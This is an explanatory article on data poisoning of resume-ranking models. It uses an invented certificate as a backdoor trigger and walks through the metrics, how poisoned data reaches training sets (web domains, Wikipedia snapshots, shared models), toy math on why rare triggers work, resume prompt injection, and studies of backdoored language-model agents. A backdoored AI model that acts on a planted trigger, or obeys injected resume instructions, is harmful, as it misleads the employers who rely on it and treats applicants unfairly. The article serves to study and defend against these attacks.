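# Data poisoning that plants hidden triggers in a model, with resume ranking as the example

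## What does it mean to poison a resume-ranking model?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. These added or altered examples are called poisoned examples. The best-known form of the attack plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or some other attribute the attacker chooses. The model works normally on every other input.

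A resume ranker is a model that scores the applications for a job and sorts them. Employers use rankers mainly because they receive so many applications. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) attributes most of the rejections to AI filtering. When so few applications reach a person, a high rank is valuable, and some people will have a reason to tamper with the ranker.

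### How a ranker learns and ranks

Many rankers learn from records of what recruiters did. In *ConFit v2*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one on anonymised files from a hiring company. Each resume-job pair was labelled 1 if the candidate got an interview and 0 if not. Their model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word or document. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The score is the cosine similarity of the resume's embedding and the job's, which is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction.

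Training moves accepted resumes towards their jobs and other resumes away. For each accepted pair the algorithm computes

loss = −log( e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(s⁻)) )

where s⁺ is the score of the accepted resume and the s⁻ are the scores of resumes that serve as bad matches. With one bad match and equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the accepted resume climbs to 0.8 and the bad match drops to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.44. The algorithm nudges the model's weights, over and over, in whatever direction lowers this number. Nothing in the formula asks why a resume was a good match, only whether the record marks it as one.

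*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model scores each CV separately from 0 to 100, a program sorts the scores from high to low, and the top k CVs go forward, with k chosen by the employer. An attacker who can raise one CV's score therefore doesn't need to change any others.

Newer systems often add a language model as the final step. In *ConFit v3* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an embedding model picks the 20 best resumes and a language model re-orders them. The language model's maker had already done its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on general text. Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Some firms fine-tune only an adapter, a small set of added weights that customises a language model and can be distributed as a separate file. Each of these stages has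 its own data, so poisoned examples can enter at any of them.

Honest hiring records are full of decisions that look strange, which helps an attacker because a few more do not stand out. When Yu and colleagues inspected the training cases that were hardest for their language model, many contained resumes that looked stronger than the one the employer had accepted, probably because those candidates had never applied for that job. Removing the hard cases cut the training set from about 11,700 to 4,300 and improved the ranker. In the 2025 system, 43% of errors had causes that nobody could identify from the resume and the job post alone.

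Some rankers do not learn from past decisions. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) points out that new platforms usually have no record of such decisions. Malt, a freelance marketplace with over 850,000 freelancers, has a record but considers it too sparse and biased to trust. In *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation*, Jouanneau, Jouffroy and Palyart (2026) describe how the company instead had a large language model score candidates from 0 to 1 and trained a smaller ranker to imitate those scores. An attacker trying to poison that ranker would gain little by corrupting recruiters' decisions, and would have to target the large model or the profiles it scores.

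### The running example

A fictional logistics company trains a ranker on 10,000 past applications for warehouse planner jobs, each labelled "interviewed" or "not interviewed". When a new opening draws 400 applications, the ranker sends the top 20, or 5%, to a recruiter. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the ranker sends to the recruiter. If 100 of the 400 applicants are over fifty and 3 of them reach the recruiter, that group's selection rate is 3%.

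The attacker's trigger is the name of an invented certificate, the "Corvane Certificate in Flow Planning". Because the certificate doesn't exist, no honest applicant will list it and set off the backdoor by accident.

Mara Quill is one of the 400 applicants, and her resume is decent but unremarkable. A ranker trained on honest records puts her 180th. The table uses made-up positions to show where she could rank under different kinds of interference.

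| Situation | Training records | Mara's resume | Mara's place | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Honest | As she wrote it | 180th | Usual order |
| Backdoor | Some poisoned examples list the certificate | One added line naming the certificate | 6th (180th without the line) | Usual order |
| Targeted poisoning without a trigger | Some poisoned examples resemble her career | As she wrote it | 11th | Almost the usual order |
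| General sabotage | Many misleading examples | As she wrote it | Could be anywhere | Scrambled |
| Input manipulation | Honest | Extra keywords, or a hidden instruction | 90th | Usual order |

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

In the backdoor case, past applications that list the Corvane certificate are labeled "interviewed" more often than their other contents would justify. The model learns this association, so Mara's added line raises her ranking the way years of experience otherwise would. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, distinguish backdoors from other poisoning because the attacker has to act twice, first on the training data and then on the input. The second step is hard in many settings, but in hiring it only requires submitting a job application.

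Three numbers describe a backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, so 50 altered records out of 10,000 is a rate of 0.5%. The attack success rate is how often the model does what the attacker wants when the input contains the trigger. A tester could add the certificate line to 200 ordinary resumes, one at a time, and count how many rise into the top 20. If 180 do, the rate is 90%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An effective backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged, so an employer who checks the ranker against last year's interview decisions will find nothing wrong.

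It also matters who assigns the labels. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example carries a label that an honest reviewer would also give. For example, a recruiter might in good faith mark a strong application that mentions the certificate as "interviewed". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that clean-label backdoors usually take more poisoned examples but rest on a more realistic assumption, since many attackers can submit data but not label it.

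### Poisoning without a trigger

Targeted poisoning without a trigger changes the model's results for a chosen person, company or group whose inputs have no added mark. If Mara is the target, she may not know it. The poisoned examples share features with her resume, such as a former employer, a degree or a turn of phrase. Her ranking rises if those examples are labeled "interviewed" and falls if they are labeled "not interviewed."

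The clearest early demonstration comes from a 2008 paper by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, which describes a hypothetical contractor who wants rivals' bids to go to the victim's spam folder. The contractor sends the victim spam containing the names of the rivals' companies, products and staff. The filter trains on these messages and becomes more likely to classify the real bids as spam. Nelson and colleagues tested this with 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target message, the filter's classification still changed for 60% of the targets. The attack messages were spam, so their labels were correct. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

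General sabotage aims to make the model bad at its job. In an example from the same 2008 work, the attacker sends spam containing an entire dictionary, so that the filter comes to treat ordinary words as evidence of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter was no longer worth using. That 1% somewhat understates the scale of the attack, because the messages were enormous. At 2% of the inbox, they held more than six times as many words as all the honest mail together. Sabotaging a ranker is nearly useless to someone who wants a particular candidate hired. It would also be easy to notice, because the recruiter would find applicants with unrelated experience in the top 20. NIST says that routine monitoring of accuracy usually reveals attacks of this type.

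### Changing the resume and leaving the model alone

People often use "poisoning" for tricks that don't change the training data. In hiring, the oldest of these is keyword stuffing. Samadi, Banerjee and Nilizadeh (2021), in *Attacks against Ranking Algorithms with Text Embeddings*, ranked 100 real resumes against 50 job descriptions, then worked out which words from each description would raise a given resume the most. A doctored resume rose 16 places on average. Adding 20 two-word phrases raised it 30 places, but adding 50 raised it only about 28, so more phrases don't always help. Samadi and colleagues explicitly distinguish their attack from poisoning because the attacker learns how the ranker behaves but doesn't alter its training.

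Prompt injection, the language-model version of this trick, is text placed in an input, such as a resume, to steer the model that reads it. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) examines it with a model that receives a job posting and ten resumes and ranks the resumes, with a short justification for each. The prompt tells the model to judge only by the posting and the text of the resumes, but this gives no protection when the injected instruction is part of a resume's text.

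Running Mara's altered resume through a second ranker of the same design, trained on records known to be honest, would help distinguish keyword stuffing from a backdoor. Stuffed keywords should work about as well on the second ranker as on the first, but the Corvane line should have almost no effect, because it depends on the poisoned examples. An employer can strip hidden text out of a resume, but a backdoor stays in the model after the resume is gone. The distinction blurs if a stuffed resume earns an interview and the company later retrains on that record, because the manipulated input is then training data.

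### Early history

The word "poisoning" has caused confusion since the field began. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the spam-filter attacks of 2004, when most of what people called poisoning meant adding innocent words to a spam message to get that message delivered. Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University came closer to the modern meaning in a 2004 report. They added common English words to the spam that a filter trained on, as well as the spam they tested it with. Precision, the share of flagged messages that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. NIST dates the first poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generates signatures for computer worms.

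Backdoors first appeared in image recognition in 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a traffic-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it, and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary signs. They assumed the attacker was the firm that trained the model. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker with much less access, who knew neither the model nor its training data. By adding about 50 images to a set of roughly 600,000, this attacker got a face-recognition system to accept the trigger over 90% of the time. The models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the basic set-up.

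### Skewed records without an attacker

A resume ranker can treat a harmless phrase as decisive even when nobody has tampered with the model or its data. Reuters' *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women* reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained models on ten years of resumes, most of them from men. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the tool learned to mark down resumes containing the word "women's". Amazon edited it to treat such terms as neutral, but could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways, and abandoned it by early 2017.

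Mechanically, this looks a lot like a backdoor, because a word in the resume shifts the score through a learned association. The difference is where the association came from. Amazon's model learned it from accurate records of who had applied, while the poisoned records in the running example are false. Someone who looked only at the finished model might well be unable to tell which had happened. Bias and poisoning can also overlap, since Goldblum and colleagues cite work in which the attacker's sole aim was to make a model less fair across a population.

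### Who stands to gain

The applicant has the most obvious motive to poison the model but is usually in the weakest position to do it. Mara can submit a resume, but she can't control how a recruiter labels it, and hers is only one of 10,000. The seller of the bogus certificate might profit more from an attack, since a single backdoor would work for every customer.

A rival firm might want good candidates to rank low. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) opens with a business that trains a customer's spam filter to discard a competitor's promotions. The equivalent in hiring would be a staffing agency that pushes another agency's candidates down the list. Like the applicant, the agency is outside the company and can influence the model only through the data the company collects.

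Chen and colleagues considered an insider on the team that gathers and labels the data, who could easily add a few dozen records. At the logistics company, this could be a recruiter or a database administrator who changes "not interviewed" to "interviewed" on 50 old files.

The vendor that supplies the ranker has the most control, because it could poison the data, change the training procedure or set the weights directly. In the arrangement Gu and colleagues studied, the customer tests the delivered model on private data and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough, but a backdoored model is built to pass that test. The vendor has a reputation and contracts to lose, however, so a dishonest employee or someone who has broken into its systems seems a more likely culprit than the company itself.

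## How can an outsider's examples reach the training data?

An applicant, a rival agency or the seller of the Corvane certificate can't edit the training file, so each has to write something and hope the company collects it. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish outsiders who send material straight to whoever compiles the data from those who leave it on the web for a crawler to find. Both can reach a resume ranker, because applications go directly to the company and the maker of the ranker's underlying language model probably trained it on much of the public web.

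### Applications kept for retraining

The most direct way for an outsider to reach the training data is to apply for a job, provided that someone later trains on old applications. There is good evidence from Britain that this happens. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, audited makers of AI tools that find, screen and select candidates, and published the results in 2024 in its *AI in recruitment outcomes report*. Almost all the providers had trained and tested their tools on candidate information already collected from recruiters, according to *AI in recruitment*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. They had usually anonymised the information or replaced the names, but that would leave a line about a certificate in place. The providers had agreed to the audit, so they may be more careful than the rest of the industry.

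People who never apply for a job can also end up in the training data. Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report*, a commentary from a barristers' chambers, says some providers scraped the internet to help with recruitment and then reused the candidates' data to train their tools. Anyone can post a public profile, even for a person who doesn't exist.

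An applicant controls every word of the resume, and an employer has little reason to verify the certificates of people it doesn't interview. But the company's decision determines the label. If the company rejects Mara, her file becomes a training example that links the certificate to rejection. A hundred weak applications that list the certificate would hurt its seller, because their rejections would strengthen that link.

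Testing the ranker may not expose the poisoned examples. Simmons & Simmons say that providers generally kept training and test data separate, though one may have used the same data for both. Even if a company keeps the two sets separate, drawing both from the same pool of applications will put poisoned examples in each, and the model will be scored as correct when it follows them.

### How the ranker's own selections can supply the label

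The recruiter at the logistics company reads 20 of the 400 applications for an opening. The company files the other 380 as "not interviewed", although nobody has looked at them. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of resume screening that uses archived applications, describes the underlying "selective labels" problem, in which the archive shows hiring and offer outcomes only for applicants who got an interview. When a ranker's scores determine which applications the recruiter reads, and the company retrains the ranker on the results, the old scores partly determine the new labels.

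Suppose the company has ten openings a year and retrains at the end of each year. All the numbers here are invented.

1. In the first year the certificate has no effect on the score. Out of 4,000 applications, 200 reach the recruiter, who interviews 100. The seller has 40 customers among the applicants, mostly people with strong records. On merit, 16 of them reach the recruiter and 8 get interviews.
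2. The company adds the year's files to its original 10,000. Of the 40 new files that list the certificate, 8 (20%) carry the label "interviewed". Of the other 3,960, only 92 (2.3%) do. The recruiter made every one of these decisions honestly.
3. The company retrains. The customers' strong records explain the gap, and an ideal learner would credit nothing else. Real models tend to spread credit over features that occur together, so the certificate probably gains some weight.
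4. In the second year the seller signs up 40 ordinary customers. Without the line, 2 of them would reach the recruiter. Suppose the line raises that to 10. The recruiter finds them unimpressive and interviews 3, when the usual rate would give 5.
5. The company retrains again. Three out of 40 is 7.5%, about three times the rate for everyone else. The association is weaker than it was in the first year, but the new files still support it.

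The recruiter's decisions can limit the certificate's effect. If the recruiter had rejected all 10 customers, the certificate would have started to count against its holders. That check disappears if the company labels everyone the ranker sends to the recruiter as a good match, which is a tempting way to get more positive examples. In the second year, 10 of the 40 customers (25%) would then have the good label, compared with just under 5% of the other applicants, and the data would not reflect the recruiter's doubts.

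The loop also depends on treating unread applications as rejections. Among the 200 files that the recruiter read in the first year, 8 of the 16 certificate holders got an interview, and so did 92 of the other 184. Both rates are 50%, so those files alone would give a model no basis for scoring certificate holders higher. But a training set limited to those files would be much smaller and would include only people the old ranker scored highly.

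Some of the other assumptions are easy to meet. The company has to keep the full resume text, including the certificate's name. Forty customers have to apply to one employer, making up 1% of its applicants, which is perhaps enough for a curious recruiter to look the certificate up. The third step is the least certain, because how much credit the certificate gains depends on the model and on how closely the certificate line tracks real ability. After the first year, the poisoning rate would be just under 0.3%, or 40 files in 14,000.

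A preference that nobody planted could enter the training data through the same loop. Xu and Li (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models favour resumes they wrote themselves. In their simulations, candidates who used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people with human-written resumes. A company that trained its next ranker on such shortlists would risk teaching it the same preference.

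### Clicks and hired annotators

Some systems learn from weaker signs of interest than an interview, such as a recruiter opening or saving a profile. At the logistics company, only staff can produce those clicks. A job platform with thousands of employers is more exposed, because an outsider can create a candidate profile, open an employer account and repeatedly choose that profile, controlling both the text and the label. Goldblum and colleagues describe equivalent attacks on recommender systems, where fake users' ratings get a product recommended to real customers, and on social networks, where attackers can get a person or group recommended as a connection. Platforms have other reasons to look for fake accounts, so there is already at least one check on this route.

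A company with no usable record of decisions may pay people to grade resumes against job posts. Unlike Mara, these annotators control the label but usually can't change the text. A dishonest annotator could give high grades to every resume from a particular university, which would be targeted poisoning without a trigger. But to get the Corvane certificate into a resume, the annotator would need an accomplice who applies. Having several people grade each resume makes a single dishonest grader easier to spot, though it helps less if the company has outsourced the whole job to one contractor and checks only the finished file.

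### Public text and web-scale datasets

For a long time researchers studied what poisoned web data would do without asking how an attacker would get it into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could do this.

The first attack works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who uses such a list downloads the images themselves. Some of the domains expire over the years, and whoever buys one decides what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million, for less than $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought several domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

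The buyer of a domain, like a job applicant, can't write the labels, because the captions are fixed in the list and only the images can change. Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by picking addresses whose captions already suited their purpose. In a simulation on their own copy of the data, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set. The trained model then misclassified a chosen image as they intended 60% of the time. An attacker who can't write labels may therefore still be able to choose among labels that other people wrote.

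The second way is to edit Wikipedia articles just before they are copied into one of the site's regular snapshots, which it publishes for others to reuse. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Articles were copied in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could estimate when most of them would be copied to within about half an hour. They calculated from records of past edits that an attacker with good timing could alter 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and they expected limits on editing and bans on abusive users to keep the real figure lower.

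They also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains this way. In one dataset, a single domain fit the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator serving advertisements.

Six of the datasets now come with hashes, digital fingerprints that no longer match if an image changes, and the most popular download tool can check them. But the check can reject much of a dataset. For one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded the images. Three large datasets released after the paper first came out had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order or holding back each snapshot while trusted editors clean it.

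There is now more reason to worry about public text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) trained language models from scratch with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, then trained them further on clean data to become agents that carry out commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. The attack still worked occasionally when only 0.0005% of the pretraining text was poisoned. Even these small percentages can amount to a lot of text, since Carlini and colleagues mention 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as the appropriate amount for one very large model. At that size, 0.1% is 11 billion tokens and 0.0005% is 55 million, very roughly the length of 400 novels.

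This would be an odd way for Mara to get one job. It makes more sense for the certificate's seller, whose customers apply to many employers. The seller could also fill the web with pages that praise the certificate, and it would be hard to distinguish marketing from poisoning. It is much less certain that any of this would get through the model maker's filtering and affect how a ranker scores resumes.

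### Downloaded datasets, models and adapters

A company that doesn't want to build a ranker from scratch can download a dataset of labelled resumes, a trained model or an adapter. Whoever published the file controlled everything in it, including the labels. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described this kind of supply route for coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can lead these agents to run an attacker's code.

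*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month by a partly overlapping team, describes an attacker who fine-tunes an open model on poisoned data and publishes the result with an attractive description. Some of the backdoored models did better than the original on standard tests, so a user comparing scores would have had a reason to choose the poisoned one. Syros and colleagues point out that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) had already tested three attacks, all of which worked: poisoned fine-tuning data, base models with a backdoor built in, and tampering in the environment where an agent's training examples are gathered.

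These experiments involved agents that take actions on a computer, whereas a ranker only produces a score. The damage would be different, but the attack would still begin with someone downloading a file that a stranger made. The attacker's main difficulty is that they can't control who uses the model after publishing it. Advertising the file as a resume scorer would at least attract people who want to rank resumes.

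Attackers already use the sites where people share models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that a scan of 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face, a popular one, found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Two of the files had ordinary malware attached, and the attackers had rigged the template that formats each prompt. Despite the headline, none of the five was a case of data poisoning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malicious code and behaviour learned in training as separate threats. A scanner that looks for malicious code could miss a backdoored resume ranker, because the file would contain only numbers.

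### Insiders and vendors

An insider who edits old files can change both the text and its label. The company's check on this is a log of who changed what, which helps only if someone reads it. At the vendor, a person with access to the finished model may not need the training data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports on a method that plants a backdoor through small changes to a model, without retraining.

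An outsider can also reach the training data by becoming a customer, if the vendor pools its customers' records to train one ranker for all of them. A staffing agency could buy the product, submit its own candidates and record its own decisions about them. It would not need a dishonest employee at the vendor or the logistics company. Contracts might forbid this, but to enforce that, the vendor would have to distinguish one customer's odd decisions from the normal variation among customers.

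All the costs in the table except the $60 are rough judgments. Plausibility is judged for an attacker who wants to change who gets hired, a narrower aim than damaging a model.

| Route | What the attacker controls | Cost | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications kept for retraining | Text only; the label comes from the recruiter or the ranker's own selections | Low per application, but it takes many applicants and perhaps years | Moderate for a certificate seller, low for one applicant |
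| Clicks on a shared job platform | Text and label, through fake accounts | Low to moderate | Moderate where employer accounts are easy to open |
| Hired annotators | Label only | A bribe or a job | Low if several people grade each resume |
| Public text for pretraining | Text only | Under $60 a year for 0.01% of one image dataset in 2023; unknown for text that would sway a ranker | Low for one employer |
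| Downloaded dataset, model or adapter | Everything in the file | Moderate skill and some computing | Moderate, though the attacker can't choose who downloads it |
| Another customer of the same vendor | Text and label for its own records | A subscription | Moderate if the vendor pools data |
| Insider at the employer | Text and label | Little money, but a risk of dismissal or prosecution | High for someone with access and a motive |
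| Vendor's staff, or an intruder there | Data, training and the finished model | Low for staff, high for an intruder | Low, with the widest effect |

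## How do a few examples teach a model to respond to a trigger?

The training algorithm treats poisoned examples like any others, however they entered the training data. It adjusts the model's weights until the predictions fit the labels as well as they can, and the backdoor is a side effect of that fitting. A model with one adjustable weight is enough to show the whole process.

### A toy ranker

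Suppose the logistics company's ranker scores each resume as

score = merit + w × t

where merit stands for everything ordinary in the resume, such as experience and qualifications, and t is 1 if the resume names the Corvane certificate and 0 if it doesn't. To keep things simple, the model already knows how to judge merit, and w is the only thing it still has to learn. The logistic function σ turns the score into a probability that the applicant gets an interview:

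σ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%.

For each resume in the training file, the loss is −log of the probability the model gives to the recorded label, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training minimises the sum of these losses plus a penalty of (λ/2)w². Such penalties, known as regularisation, are a standard way to stop a model from learning large weights from little evidence. A larger λ increases the penalty for a given w.

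The attacker now gets n poisoned examples into the file. Each is a weak resume, with a merit of −2, that names the certificate and carries the label "interviewed". No honest resume names the certificate, so w plays no part in any honest score, and the honest resumes have no influence on w. Each poisoned resume pushes w up by 1 − σ(w − 2), the gap between its label, which counts as 1, and the model's current prediction. The penalty pulls w back down by λw. Training settles where the two are equal:

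λw = n(1 − σ(w − 2))

With λ = 1 and n = 50, w starts at 0 and the model gives each poisoned resume a 12% chance of an interview. The 50 gaps of 0.88 add up to a push of 44, and the penalty's pull is zero. The gaps shrink as w rises. At w = 4.35, each gap is 0.087, and the total push of 4.35 matches the pull of the penalty. A weak candidate who names the certificate now has a score of 2.35 and a 91% chance of an interview.

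| Poisoned resumes (n) | w | Weak candidate without the certificate | Weak candidate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 2.22 | 12% | 55% |
| 50 | 4.35 | 12% | 91% |
| 500 | 6.35 | 12% | 99% |

The first five poisoned resumes raise w more than the next 45 do, because an example that the model already fits changes w very little. In this equation, w depends only on the ratio n/λ, so making the penalty ten times stricter has the same effect as removing nine out of ten poisoned resumes.

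### Why clean accuracy does not move

For every honest applicant, w is multiplied by zero, so their scores, their order and the ranker's clean accuracy are the same as they would be without the poisoning.

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for linear models, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. If a feature is zero in all the clean data and is the only nonzero feature in the poisoned example, the best model trained with that example makes the same predictions on clean inputs as the best model trained without it. They checked this by adding an all-zero feature to real datasets. On 100 random test examples, the clean and poisoned models agreed to two decimal places.

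A poisoned resume has ordinary contents as well as the trigger. If the model is learning to judge merit at the same time, 50 weak resumes labelled "interviewed" will also teach it to overrate weak resumes in general. In the toy model, this distortion shrinks as the backdoor grows. At the start, the 50 resumes pull on the ordinary weights about as hard as 44 completely wrong predictions would. Once the trigger's weight, w, reaches 4.35, it accounts for most of the odd labels, and the pull falls to the equivalent of about four wrong predictions in a training set of more than 10,000 resumes.

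### Why a common word makes a poor trigger

Now let the trigger be "Excel", and suppose 1,000 honest resumes contain it. For simplicity they all have a merit of −2, and recruiters interviewed 12% of them, as their merit predicts. These resumes push back. Whenever w is above zero, the model predicts too many interviews for honest Excel users, and their labels pull w down again:

λw = 50(1 − σ(w − 2)) − 1000(σ(w − 2) − 0.12)

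With λ = 1, the solution is about 0.35. Fifty poisoned resumes with "Excel" as the trigger raise a weak candidate's chance from 12% to 16%, whereas fifty with the invented certificate raised it to 91%. To reach 91% with "Excel", the attacker would need roughly 9,200 poisoned resumes. The ranker would then also give every other weak applicant who knows Excel a 91% chance, and recruiters would notice.

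Experiments mostly agree with the toy example that rarer trigger words work better, although the size of the effect varies. *BFClass* (2021), a study of how to train text classifiers without backdoors, found that the poisoning rate needed for 90% attack success rose almost linearly with the share of documents containing the trigger word. For BERT, a widely used language model, each extra percentage point in that share added roughly 0.09 points to the minimum poisoning rate. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) poisoned 5% of a set of film reviews with each of four trigger words and found that success increased as the word became rarer, from "strong" to "vigorous". In *BadNL* (2020), rare words had only a slight advantage, because nearly every setting reached almost 100% success.

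Clean examples don't weaken a backdoor if they don't train the part of the model that holds it. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) fine-tuned a backdoored pretrained model on 8,000 clean texts, in which each of the nine trigger words appeared between 128 and 40,124 times. The common triggers were expected to lose their effect, but most did not. The paper's tentative explanation is that fine-tuning on product reviews changes how the model handles words about sentiment and has little effect on other words.

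An effective trigger changes an input in a direction in which the clean data hardly vary. The Corvane certificate is the extreme case, because the clean data don't vary at all in that direction. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) showed that the direction of least variance works best for data that follow a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar result for linear models trained with squared error and reported the same pattern in an image-recognition network.

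Flynn and colleagues also found that as they made the trigger stronger in the training images, attack success on a test trigger of fixed strength rose to a peak and then fell. The toy model behaves the same way. Suppose it counts mentions, and the 50 poisoned resumes name the certificate three times each, so that t = 3. A smaller w is then enough to fit their labels, and training stops when w is about 2.09 instead of 4.35. A weak candidate who names the certificate once gets a 52% chance, well below the earlier 91%. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) reached a compatible conclusion by a different analysis, in which poisoned images were more powerful the closer they were to clean ones.

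### Training on pairs, and pushing candidates down

Many rankers learn from comparisons between applicants. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes a well-known family of such methods, developed for web search. In the simplest form, the model's probability that item i should rank above item j is

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j)

where s_i and s_j are their scores. (Burges includes a scale factor, set to 1 here.) If the records put i above j, the loss for the pair is log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))). The loss in the embedding-based ranker that Yu and colleagues trained reduces to this formula when there is only one bad match.

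Suppose a poisoned resume with a merit of −2, labelled "interviewed", is paired with an honest rejected applicant with a merit of 0. The model's probability that the first beats the second is σ(w − 2), so this pair affects w exactly as much as one poisoned resume did before. But a single resume can belong to many pairs. Comparing each of five poisoned resumes with ten rejected applicants gives 50 pairs, and w again comes out at 4.35. Software that averages over pairs instead of adding them up would reduce or remove this multiplying effect.

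When both applicants in a pair name the certificate, w cancels out of s_i − s_j. The model learns nothing about the certificate from such a pair. At hiring time, the line gives neither applicant an edge over the other, so the seller's product loses value as more people buy it.

LambdaRank, a refinement that Burges describes, multiplies each pair's push by how much a measure of ranking quality would change if the two items swapped places. The measure gives the most weight to the top of the list, so a poisoned resume labelled "interviewed" that ranks far down would get an especially strong push when paired with a rejected applicant near the top. This suits an attacker who needs a place in the top 20 and gains nothing from a move from 300th to 200th.

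Demoting candidates uses the same calculation with the signs reversed. Suppose the poisoned resumes are strong, with a merit of +2, and the attacker labels them "not interviewed". With 5, 50 and 500 of them, w settles at −2.22, −4.35 and −6.35, and the trigger lowers a strong candidate's chance of an interview from 88% to 45%, 9% and 1%, respectively. In practice, the attacker can't add a line to someone else's resume, so the trigger has to be something the victims already include, such as the name of the rival staffing agency that represents them.

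Pairwise training always pushes one item down as it pushes the other up. Burges pictures the two pushes as arrows of equal length pointing in opposite directions. If the applicants who lose to the poisoned resumes share a feature that the poisoned resumes lack, the weight on that feature will fall. So an attack that promotes one agency's candidates may also demote another's.

### Poisoned examples with honest labels

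A weak resume labelled "interviewed" may look suspicious to anyone who reads it. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by placing the trigger only in examples whose labels are right. The cost is that such examples teach the model much less, because it can already explain the label without the trigger. In the toy, replacing −2 with a higher merit for the poisoned resumes shows how much is lost:

| Merit of the poisoned resumes | Chance that an honest recruiter would interview them | w with 50 of them | Weak candidate's chance with the certificate | Number needed to raise that chance to 91% |
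|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 4.35 | 91% | 50 |
| 0 | 50% | 2.82 | 69% | About 340 |
| +2 | 88% | 1.49 | 37% | About 2,500 |

The last column depends heavily on λ and on the chosen merits, so it does not predict results for real systems. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (Gupta, 2023) gives a lower figure, reporting that attacks that leave the labels unchanged usually need up to ten times as many poisoned examples as attacks that change them. Gupta cut the number needed to as little as a fifth by altering the examples to make them harder for the model to classify.

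The table also assumes that every poisoned resume is labelled "interviewed", which no applicant can arrange. Suppose the seller's customers all have a merit of +2 and the recruiter interviews 88% of them. The 12% who are not interviewed then lower w by as much as the other 88% raise it, so w stays at zero. A clean-label backdoor therefore needs someone who can pick resumes after the recruiter has labelled them, or a recruiter who interviews certificate holders slightly more often than their merit warrants. The seller's retraining loop could work without either, but only because real models judge merit imperfectly.

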